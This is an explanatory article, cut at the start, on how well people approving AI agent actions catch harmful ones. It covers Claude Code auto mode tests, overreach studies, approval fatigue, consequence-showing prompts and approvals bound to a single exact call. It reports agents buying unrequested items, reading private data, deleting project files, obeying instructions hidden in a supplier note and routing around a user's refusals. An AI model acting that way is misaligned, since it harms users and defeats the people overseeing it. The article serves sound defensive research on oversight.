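| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A cautious company might have a person review the commands that auto mode allows. In this experiment, that would have stopped 943 harmful commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 14.6% of the harmful commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, not six. The commands that auto mode missed were probably also harder for people to recognise as harmful.

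### Tiredness explains only part of it

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat as sessions went on.

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the results compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Still, critics of constant prompting would predict a decline.

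Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work. These figures suggest that approvers would still miss most dangerous commands if an operator cut the number of prompts per session.

The experiment could have underestimated how often people stop harmful actions. A tester in a disposable environment has little to lose, and might reasonably approve a command that would alarm them on their own computer, although knowing that someone was watching could have made them more careful. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while the caption of its chart, reproduced by Willison, calls them "paid developers". Someone who rarely uses a command line would find a destructive command harder to spot.

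Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. These figures matter because a reviewer that blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate. Auto mode probably didn't reach 89% that way, since its false positive rate at launch was low, but that rate was measured on different calls.

The planted commands were also blatantly dangerous. Real overreach tends to look like part of the job, and auto mode has done worse on it in both Anthropic's launch tests and the stress test by Ji and colleagues. The 89% and 13.6% figures therefore apply to obvious danger, and there is no reason to expect that the same testers would have been better at spotting subtle harm.

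### Supervising an assistant for a day

The higher figure comes from a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people in the United States who did not work in software and analysed the results of 113 of them. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had requested.

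Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- In the first group, 34 people approved or refused each of the 18 actions.
- In the second, 44 people had help from a model. It let eight of the necessary actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant.
- In the third, 35 people began by writing four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the rules and ran automatically.

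People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions, compared with 53.9% for those with the model's help and 39.6% (97 of 245) for those with their own rules. After adjustment for differences between actions, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the group with the model's help was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

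In the second group, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, so overreach went ahead only when people approved it. They approved 142 of the 308 resulting prompts. If the system had blocked the flagged actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Ji and colleagues had suggested that auto mode ask the user in doubtful cases, and Yan's result shows a drawback of doing so. However, the model made only one set of 18 decisions, which everyone in the group shared.

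### Why Yan's participants caught so much more

The people in Yan's study who had to approve or reject each action had no software background, yet they caught more than four times as large a share of harmful actions as Anthropic's testers did. They also allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they were not simply refusing everything.

The task people were given probably matters most. Yan told participants, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts", so judging requests was their whole task. Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study, where a permission prompt is an interruption.

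Harmful requests were also far more common in Yan's study. Seven of 18 actions were overreach, so a participant who had just seen the assistant try to read private messages had good reason to read the next request carefully. Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command per session, and they had learned from the earlier prompts to expect harmless ones. The number of prompts also differed, with at most 18 in Yan's study and sometimes more than 50 in Anthropic's. This can't explain much of the gap, though, because Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

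The kind of harm also matters. Anyone can tell that they didn't ask for a lounge pass, especially when the approval request names it plainly and gives the price, but recognising a destructive command takes technical knowledge. However, the harms in Yan's study were mild enough that approving them was not always a mistake. Of the 34 people asked to approve or reject every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind. Excluding the phone call raises that group's blocking rate from 59.6% to 67.6%.

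Incentives are harder to compare because Anthropic doesn't give the terms on which its testers were paid. If the vendor paid them per finished task, they had a reason to hurry. Yan paid participants $10 whatever they decided, for a session that took about 11 minutes on average. Neither group risked its own money or files, so low stakes can't explain why one did so much better than the other.

Neither study varied these features one at a time, so we can only guess how much each one mattered. Like Yan's participants, the shop's manager sees requests she can understand, each for a stated amount. She also has other work to do, and nearly every request she sees is legitimate, as was true for Anthropic's testers.

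### Rules that hand the decision back

The group that wrote rules did worst, but this is only limited evidence against settling permissions in advance, because most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Setup took half a minute on average. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

The 245 overreaching actions in this group break down as follows:

| What the rule said | Actions | Ran | Blocked |
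|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 ran because people approved them when prompted. The rules people had set worked as written.

Those answers were more lenient than in the other groups, for every one of the seven actions:

| Overreaching action | Approved when asked about every action | Approved after the model flagged it | Approved after an "ask" rule |
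|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Selection could explain part of this, because people who wrote "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, and they may have been the strictest judges. But it can't explain all of it. In the rules group, 31 of the 35 people saw a prompt for the lounge pass, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, against 32% among people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt the rules had already covered the risky cases, but this is speculation, because Yan didn't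 ask for their reasons.

People had some reason to choose "ask" because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything appropriate there. Even so, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that category and only ten chose "never". They couldn't know in advance which actions would come up, and "ask" seems like the careful choice.

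Participants also didn't always stick to their earlier choices. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them about similar cases in the abstract. In 56 instances, participants later got a prompt to approve an action they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them. They may have had good reasons, but operators can't rely on "ask" to preserve what users said they wanted.

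The study covered one scripted day with no real consequences, so it may not predict what people do with their own bank accounts. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the gap was larger, at 25 points, among the randomly assigned participants alone. The study provides little evidence about the narrow rules that specialists write, such as a limit on refunds above $500, because it tested broad rules set by ordinary users, who mostly declined to decide in advance.

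### What a 97% approval rate can and can't show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported when it launched auto mode. The company sees this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

That second point considerably weakens the first. If nearly all requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive approver will approve nearly all of them. Suppose five prompts in every 1,000 are harmful. A careful user refuses all five, plus 25 harmless ones for other reasons. A careless user refuses one of the five, plus 29 harmless ones at random. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the careful user's catch rate is 100% and the careless user's is 20%. In the example given by Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approved an even higher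 share, 99%.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But people can reject a plan simply because they would rather do the work another way, and a prompt for a single command seldom raises that kind of choice. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% would therefore exist even if everyone read everything.

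In the experiment, Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands after 50 prompts. That is only slightly more than the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse. The comparison is loose because the people and settings differ, but if it holds, tired approvers barely distinguish dangerous commands from ordinary ones.

Another way to tell trust from inattention is to measure effort as well as approvals. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this for a related task, reviewing agent-written code in public software projects. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. From the first tenth of a person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Over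 the same months, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

This looks like declining scrutiny, and Yu and colleagues favour that reading. But they couldn't measure the quality of the code, and all the main agents received updates during the period, so better code could also explain why approvals rose and comments fell.

### Sessions with the prompts switched off

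A catch rate applies only when someone sees a prompt, and many developers have turned off some or all of their prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule to allow shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow anything run by an interpreter such as Python. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always allowed a command for starting Codex with its own checks off.

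These habits lower the protection that prompts give overall. Suppose that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompts are on and none when they are off, and that dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session. With a quarter of sessions unprompted, the combined catch rate would be

0.75 × 13.6% ≈ 10%

Even at the 59.6% that Yan's participants managed, it would be only about 45%. Allow rules would lower both figures further.

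People can also stop an agent without refusing a prompt. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary, and 34% gave an imminent risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in. The paper also cites records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. Refusal rates therefore understate how much people do to control their agents. But an interruption has to come in time, as Summer Yue found when her agent was deleting her email.

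### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

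Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users picked their own mode, so the difference between modes doesn't show that auto mode itself cut serious harm by more than half. Auto mode was still a research preview at the time, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or have worked on different projects. Someone who expects trouble on a live database might choose manual approval, as Anthropic advises.

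The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode, perhaps because blocked attempts looked suspicious. Then 6.3% of 100 is about six harmful sessions, and 2.4% of 300 is about seven. Auto mode would have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

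Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in these results. The article that presents them also reports that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, which is good for customers and presumably for Anthropic's revenue. That interest is a reason to treat the flagged-session comparison as weak evidence, since hidden differences could affect its result. The experiment is stronger evidence because the testers and the classifier reviewed the same commands, and a modest bias could not produce a gap of 75 percentage points. It would still be useful for another organisation to repeat the experiment with developers working on projects they care about.

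### What developers say about their own habits

Developers describe themselves as somewhat more careful than the experiment suggests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some presumably do all three at different times.

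A third also said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, since the figure is self-reported. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. Another stopped caring about permissions once the requests became familiar.

However, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If that is true, people should catch plainly destructive actions more often than less obvious ones, such as sending a file to the wrong place. But Anthropic's testers mostly approved clearly dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt this.

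In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved actions this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing an agent's code and reviewing its actions seem to be separate habits.

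Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also see more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

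Both surveys relied on volunteers, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general. They also measure what people believe about themselves, which can be badly wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but they often missed faults that caused no visible failure, while feeling highly confident. That study concerned finished code, but a permission prompt resembles the case with no visible failure, because the approver has to decide before anything has gone wrong. Yan's participants likewise reported a high sense of control in all three groups, including the one that let most of the overreach through.

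The experiments count a refused action as stopped, but in real work the agent may still look for another way to get the same result. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

### Reports of lost and damaged files

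*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when nobody stops the agent. ("YOLO mode" is developers' slang for running an agent with its prompts off.) The paper collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from public bug trackers, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Someone was harmed in 158 of the cases, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone.

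Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover from the damage, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Recovery was easy in 31% and took considerable effort in the other 29%.

Zhong and colleagues found that a breakdown in the user's review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, so nobody decided whether to allow them. In 31, the person saw a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. A few reports involved both. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

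On these figures, missing prompts contributed to more of the reported damage than unhelpful ones, but simply switching the prompts back on would bring back the irritation that led people to switch them off. The user was often only the last of several defences to fail, since the model's own mistakes played a part in 168 reports and failures of other safeguards in 218.

The collection can't show how common such damage is, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a report. It is also bound to make human approval look worse than it is, because users who read a prompt and refuse it have no lost files to report.

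## What the approver sees and what the approval covers

Approvers can miss a harmful request because they don't read the prompt, or because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, had the full command on screen, so missing information doesn't explain their result. But some harmful requests look harmless to anyone who sees only the agent's next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs to test how much the prompt matters.

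### A permitted step in a forbidden task

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user allows the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's instruction only because the agent put raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

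The same thing could happen at the shop without an attacker. Suppose the support employee asks the agent to refund only the damaged items in an order, and the agent adds up the whole order by mistake. The manager then sees a $4,800 refund to a customer who did pay $4,800, and sees no sign of the mistake unless the screen also shows what the employee asked for and how the agent reached the total.

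Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of the four prompts to 20 of them. Each volunteer responded to 12 requests from an agent, six harmless and six harmful, for 960 decisions in all. The requests came from tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- A more detailed prompt added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
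- The log prompt also quoted the user's original restriction and listed everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The consequence prompt contained the same facts as the log prompt, but linked the earlier steps to the pending one and stated their combined effect above the buttons.

The consequence prompt for the invoices stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it if it was sent. The prompt didn't label this a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare the action with the restriction.

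| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Comprehension questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to about 76% with the consequence prompt. Poor prompts therefore probably account for a good part of what approvers miss, but not all of it, since volunteers with the best prompt still approved 29 of 120 harmful requests. The absolute rates are unlikely to hold at the shop because, as in Yan's study, harmful requests were far more common than they would be for the manager. Half of the requests in this study were harmful.

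### How certain the last improvement is

Most of the drop in unsafe approvals, 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points, came from giving people more facts. The other 8.3 points came from organising the same facts differently, but this effect is uncertain because it rests on a difference of ten requests. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence prompt.

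Hossain and colleagues estimate a 7.9-point reduction in unsafe approvals after adjusting for task type and length, decision order, and differences between people and scenarios. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the consequence prompt may have had no effect beyond that of the log.

A rough calculation gives much the same uncertainty. If every decision were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

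√(0.325 × 0.675 / 120 + 0.242 × 0.758 / 120) ≈ 0.058

or 5.8 points, which makes the margin of error about 11 points either way. The decisions weren't independent, because each volunteer made six of the 120, and one careless person could account for more than half of the ten-request gap. With four times as many volunteers, the margin would be about half as wide, and a real difference of eight points would probably show up clearly. The researchers also didn't register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

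The consequence prompt didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests of this kind with each prompt. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for such cases, and suggest showing how each file led to the next.

### What the extra facts cost

The consequence prompt doubled the median time per decision, from 16.3 seconds with the short description to 33.2 seconds. Volunteers also found it more demanding, with an average workload score of 43.0 compared with 27.3. They approved 103 of 120 harmless requests with the consequence prompt and 110 with the short description, though this difference could be due to chance.

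These drawbacks matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the manager reviews 1,000 refunds, five of them bad, and behaves as the volunteers did. She would stop about 1.5 more bad refunds with the consequence prompt than with the short description. She would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and, if the medians are close to the averages, spend almost five more hours on reviews. That is worthwhile if a bad refund costs $50,000, but not if it costs $60.

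The median decision was about five seconds faster with the consequence prompt than with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds. An operator who already shows approvers a full log therefore has little to lose by organising it better, even if the effect on unsafe approvals turns out to be small.

### Where the statement of consequences comes from

An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably misdescribe the consequences too. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a monitor, separate software that records the agent's actual calls and their results and keeps track of where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor assigns it the origins of everything the agent used to make it:

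origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ origins(input 2) ∪ …

This is deliberately cautious. A file of summary totals also comes from the raw invoices, so the monitor has to check how the agent derived the file as well as its source. It then classes the pending action as allowed, a violation or unknown. "Unknown" means the record is incomplete, and the approver should see that instead of a guess that the action is allowed.

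In a test without human approvers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases. When it was also allowed to block violations and unknowns directly, with an agent running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. But when the monitor could see only part of what the agent did, blocking every unknown cut the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%.

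The volunteers saw only correct statements. Nobody has tested whether approvers would notice a wrong one, and a confident but false statement might mislead them more than a bare log would.

### Tying a yes to one call

A better approval prompt helps only if the agent runs the same call the approver saw. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The employee hasn't agreed to the new order, so Tsipursky wants the change to cancel her approval and trigger a new request.

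European payment law already has such a rule, called dynamic linking. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a regulation on electronic payments, the payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and the provider may accept it only for the original amount and payee. The regulation's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) does not require a particular technology, so a provider can use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic proofs.

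A tool call can have other arguments that matter just as much, such as the order a refund belongs to. For the $50,000 refund, an approval that covers all of them could work like this:

1. The gateway fixes the call by saving the tool's name and every argument. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes such a snapshot, which the system later runs so that no value can drift while the call waits.
2. The gateway computes a digest of the saved call. A digest is a short string that works like a fingerprint, so any change to the call produces a different one.
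3. The approval screen shows the amount, customer and order number, all taken from the saved call. The agent can add an explanation, but the screen labels it as the agent's own.
4. The manager decides. The gateway records her answer with the digest, her identity, the time, an expiry and a number that makes this approval unique.
5. Before paying, the gateway computes the digest of the call it is about to run and compares it with the approved one. If they match and the approval is unused and in date, the gateway marks it as used and runs the call.

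The digest needs a standard format, because software can write the same call in several ways. If one program put the amount first and another put the customer first, the digests would differ although the refund was the same. The gateway therefore sorts the fields and removes optional spaces, which might give:

```
{"amount":50000,"currency":"USD","customer":"C-1182","order":"A-7731","tool":"refund"}
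```

If *c* is the approved call, *c′* the call about to run, and *H* the function that computes the digest of this standard form, the gateway requires

H(c′) = H(c)

A $50 refund and a $50,000 refund have different digests, so approving one can't authorise the other. Software should compare the digests, and the manager should see "$50,000" rather than a 64-character digest.

The source of the displayed details also matters when the approver is a model. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that 15 models refused 98% of bad requests when shown the actual call, but only 30% when shown the agent's account of it.

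Recording the manager's answer isn't enough if the payment software never checks the record. *Guarded Commits* (2026) says, "Logs describe past events; they do not authorize the next action." In its design, the component that carries out the action first checks the approval record against the pending call, and only that component holds the credential for the outside system. At the shop, the gateway, not the agent, would hold the password for the payment service.

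### Why an approval should work only once

Limiting each approval to a single use protects the shop from ordinary accidents. Suppose the gateway pays the refund but the connection drops before the agent gets the result. The agent may reasonably try again, and if the approval still worked, the customer would receive $100,000 in total.

The system has to check an approval and mark it as used in a single indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of a request that arrive together could both pass the check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that Microsoft's action-bound approval design checks a one-time approval for a particular action and uses it up in one step.

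An expiry limits how long an unused approval remains valid. Tsipursky suggests that a five-minute approval for a narrowly defined action is easier to audit than permission that stays with the user all afternoon. The right length depends on how quickly the facts change. Five minutes would suit a share trade, but if a refund also has to wait for the finance team, the manager's approval would expire before the payment was ready.

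### Checking the facts again when the call runs

McGuinness's draft procedure evaluates a call again after an approval, which is necessary even with a digest. If another employee refunds the same order by hand while the agent's call is waiting for approval, the digest stays the same. A snapshot has the same limitation because it preserves the call's arguments but not the state of the order.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which means that the service checks the approval again at the moment the action takes effect. The check has five parts:

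| Condition | For the $50,000 refund |
|---|---|
| The approval is live | The manager hasn't withdrawn it |
| The facts behind it are current | The order is still unrefunded, and the customer's account isn't frozen |
| Earlier steps are complete | Finance has also approved, if the shop requires it |
| The action matches exactly | The tool, customer, order and amount are the ones approved |
| The route is still valid | Nobody has cancelled the task that requested the refund |

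A single approval has to satisfy all five requirements. A live approval that doesn't match the current state of the order can't be combined with a withdrawn one that does. The shop would have to add single use to its policy as a separate requirement.

In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent prepares a software release. The person responsible withdraws approval, but the release doesn't change. A check of only the release therefore passes, so the release goes out and the task appears to have succeeded.

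Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for product flaws, all since fixed, in which the action taken didn't match the approval. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after the facts behind it had changed. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern the same product, OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

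Popular agent frameworks differ in what they check before running an approved call. In the versions Santos-Grueiro examined, the open-source frameworks LangChain and OpenHands ran the call without rechecking the approval policy or outside facts. OpenAI's Agents SDK checked that the decision belonged to that call and its arguments. In a test with LangChain, a record's owner changed it while the agent's update was waiting for approval. LangChain on its own carried out all 28 such updates, but with the extra check it carried out none.

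The agent can't be relied on to do this checking itself. In another test, the agents' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through 36 runs per model, the owner withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact. These are the runs that ended in an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could look up the status |
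|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |

The two stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but Sonnet often didn't look up the status on its own initiative. Even a model that always looked could miss a change made just after it did, so the service that makes the payment has to do the final check.

The delay from this is small. The extra software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds, while a person may take half a minute to decide.

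A bigger risk is a check that is too strict. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval applied only to the exact version of a whole record, so a change to a field the agent had never read cancelled it. In another, the approver accepted two updates to the same record together, and the first update invalidated the second. At the shop, a colleague's note about the customer's preferred delivery time would cancel the manager's approval, and the manager would have to answer another prompt. Limiting the check to facts that bear on the refund avoids most of these problems. In a further test, a narrower check let through all nine harmless updates that a broader one had refused.

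The check is harder when different services hold the approval and the money, because the approval can change just after the payment service has read it. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact action, which the approval service issues shortly before the payment. The payment service uses it up as it pays. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment can happen at most

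τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is 12 seconds. If the manager changed her mind during that time, the refund might still go through.

The reservation can be far shorter than that, since no person has to act within it. When 16 programs on cloud machines sent updates to different records at once, nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. The reservation starts only when the refund is ready to run, so the manager can take as long as the approval allows.

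### Proof of presence and proof of agreement

So far, the record shows only that someone using the manager's account approved the refund. To check that it was the manager, the shop could ask for a passkey, a secret login key that a device holds and uses to sign a message from the website. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, reached its third version in August.

The W3C standard distinguishes user presence, user verification and user consent, which are easy to conflate in an approval record. A test of user presence is typically a touch and gives a yes-or-no result. User verification requires something like a PIN or fingerprint to distinguish one user from another, although people who share a device may also share its PIN. User consent means that the user agrees to what the prompt asks, and under the standard's definition it "encompasses reading and understanding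 prompts".

A device can test the first two but not the third. The standard's introduction uses "consent" more loosely, describing a successful login as proof of the user's "presence and consent". Under the standard's stricter definition, a user who touches the device without reading the screen shows presence but not consent.

Face recognition has the same limit. Gervais points out in *What proof of human presence must mean* that a matching face doesn't by itself show that a living person took part, let alone that the person meant to approve anything. A camera can capture a face during ordinary phone use. The US standards body NIST therefore also requires a deliberate act, such as tapping a button, before a face scan counts as an intention to log in. The difference between logging in and agreeing to an action is becoming more important because Oracle announced plans in October to let companies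 require biometric checks for agents' sensitive operations.

The shop can use the manager's passkey to tie her approval to a specific refund. When she uses the passkey, the website sends a challenge, which is a string that her device signs. If the shop computes the challenge from the refund's digest and a fresh random number, the signature will be valid for that refund only. The shop can then show that the manager's device signed for $50,000 to this customer, which is much stronger evidence than a record that she logged in at about the right time.

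However, the signature doesn't prove that the screen displayed the refund correctly. Gervais describes a draft web standard, Secure Payment Confirmation, that reduces this problem for payments. The browser itself shows the payment details, and the bank or other party relying on the signature checks that the signed details match the payment it expects. For other actions, the shop has to trust the software that draws the approval screen, so the agent should have no control over that software.

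Gervais also wants records to distinguish a fresh confirmation from an action that ran under an earlier permission. If a refund was paid under a standing approval, a log entry reading "approved by manager" would wrongly suggest that the manager had looked at that refund.

Even a complete record of this kind can't prove that the approver understood the request, acted freely or decided well, as Gervais accepts. A manager who misreads $50,000 as $50.00 can still touch her own key and produce a valid signature for the exact refund the agent requested.

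## Which actions are worth an interruption

Sending a refund to the manager takes up her time and delays the customer, and she may refuse a refund that was fine. The shop therefore has to decide which calls are worth asking about. A simple model shows how the relevant facts fit together, though it is a device for explanation and too crude to set exact limits. Asking pays when

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × r × V

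where

- p is the chance that the call is harmful,
- q is the approver's catch rate,
- L is the loss if a harmful call runs,
- c is the cost of asking, in the approver's time and in delay,
- r is the chance that the approver refuses a harmless call, and
- V is the value lost when that happens.

The left side is the loss that asking is expected to prevent, and the right side is the burden of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a 1999 paper by Horvitz that argued for weighing the benefits and drawbacks before software interrupts its user.

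### The refund in dollars

Suppose that one large refund in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001) and that the manager never refuses a good one (r = 0). Asking costs $1, or about a minute of her time at $60 an hour. If she catches 13.6% of harmful refunds, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, then asking about a $50,000 refund prevents an expected loss of

0.001 × 0.136 × $50,000 = $6.80

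which is well worth a dollar. For a $500 refund the same sum comes to 7 cents, so asking loses money. The break-even point is about $7,350. On these numbers the shop's $500 limit is far too low, and it would make sense only if about one in 68 of the refunds just above it were harmful.

All of this assumes that a catch rate from an experiment carries over to the manager, which nobody has shown. With Yan's participants' catch rate of 59.6%, the break-even point drops to about $1,700.

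The value of p is just as uncertain. In OpenAI's illustration, the automated reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed. Using 1% for p would cut the break-even point tenfold, but a denied action isn't always harmful, and those were coding actions, not refunds. The shop would get a better estimate by counting how many of its past refunds were mistakes.

Wrongful refusals can add costs beyond the manager's time. Yan's participants refused 5.9% of the actions their task required. At that rate, if each wrongly refused refund costs the shop $20 in follow-up and goodwill, refusals add about $1.18 to the cost of every prompt. At Yan's catch rate, this raises the break-even point from $1,700 to about $3,700.

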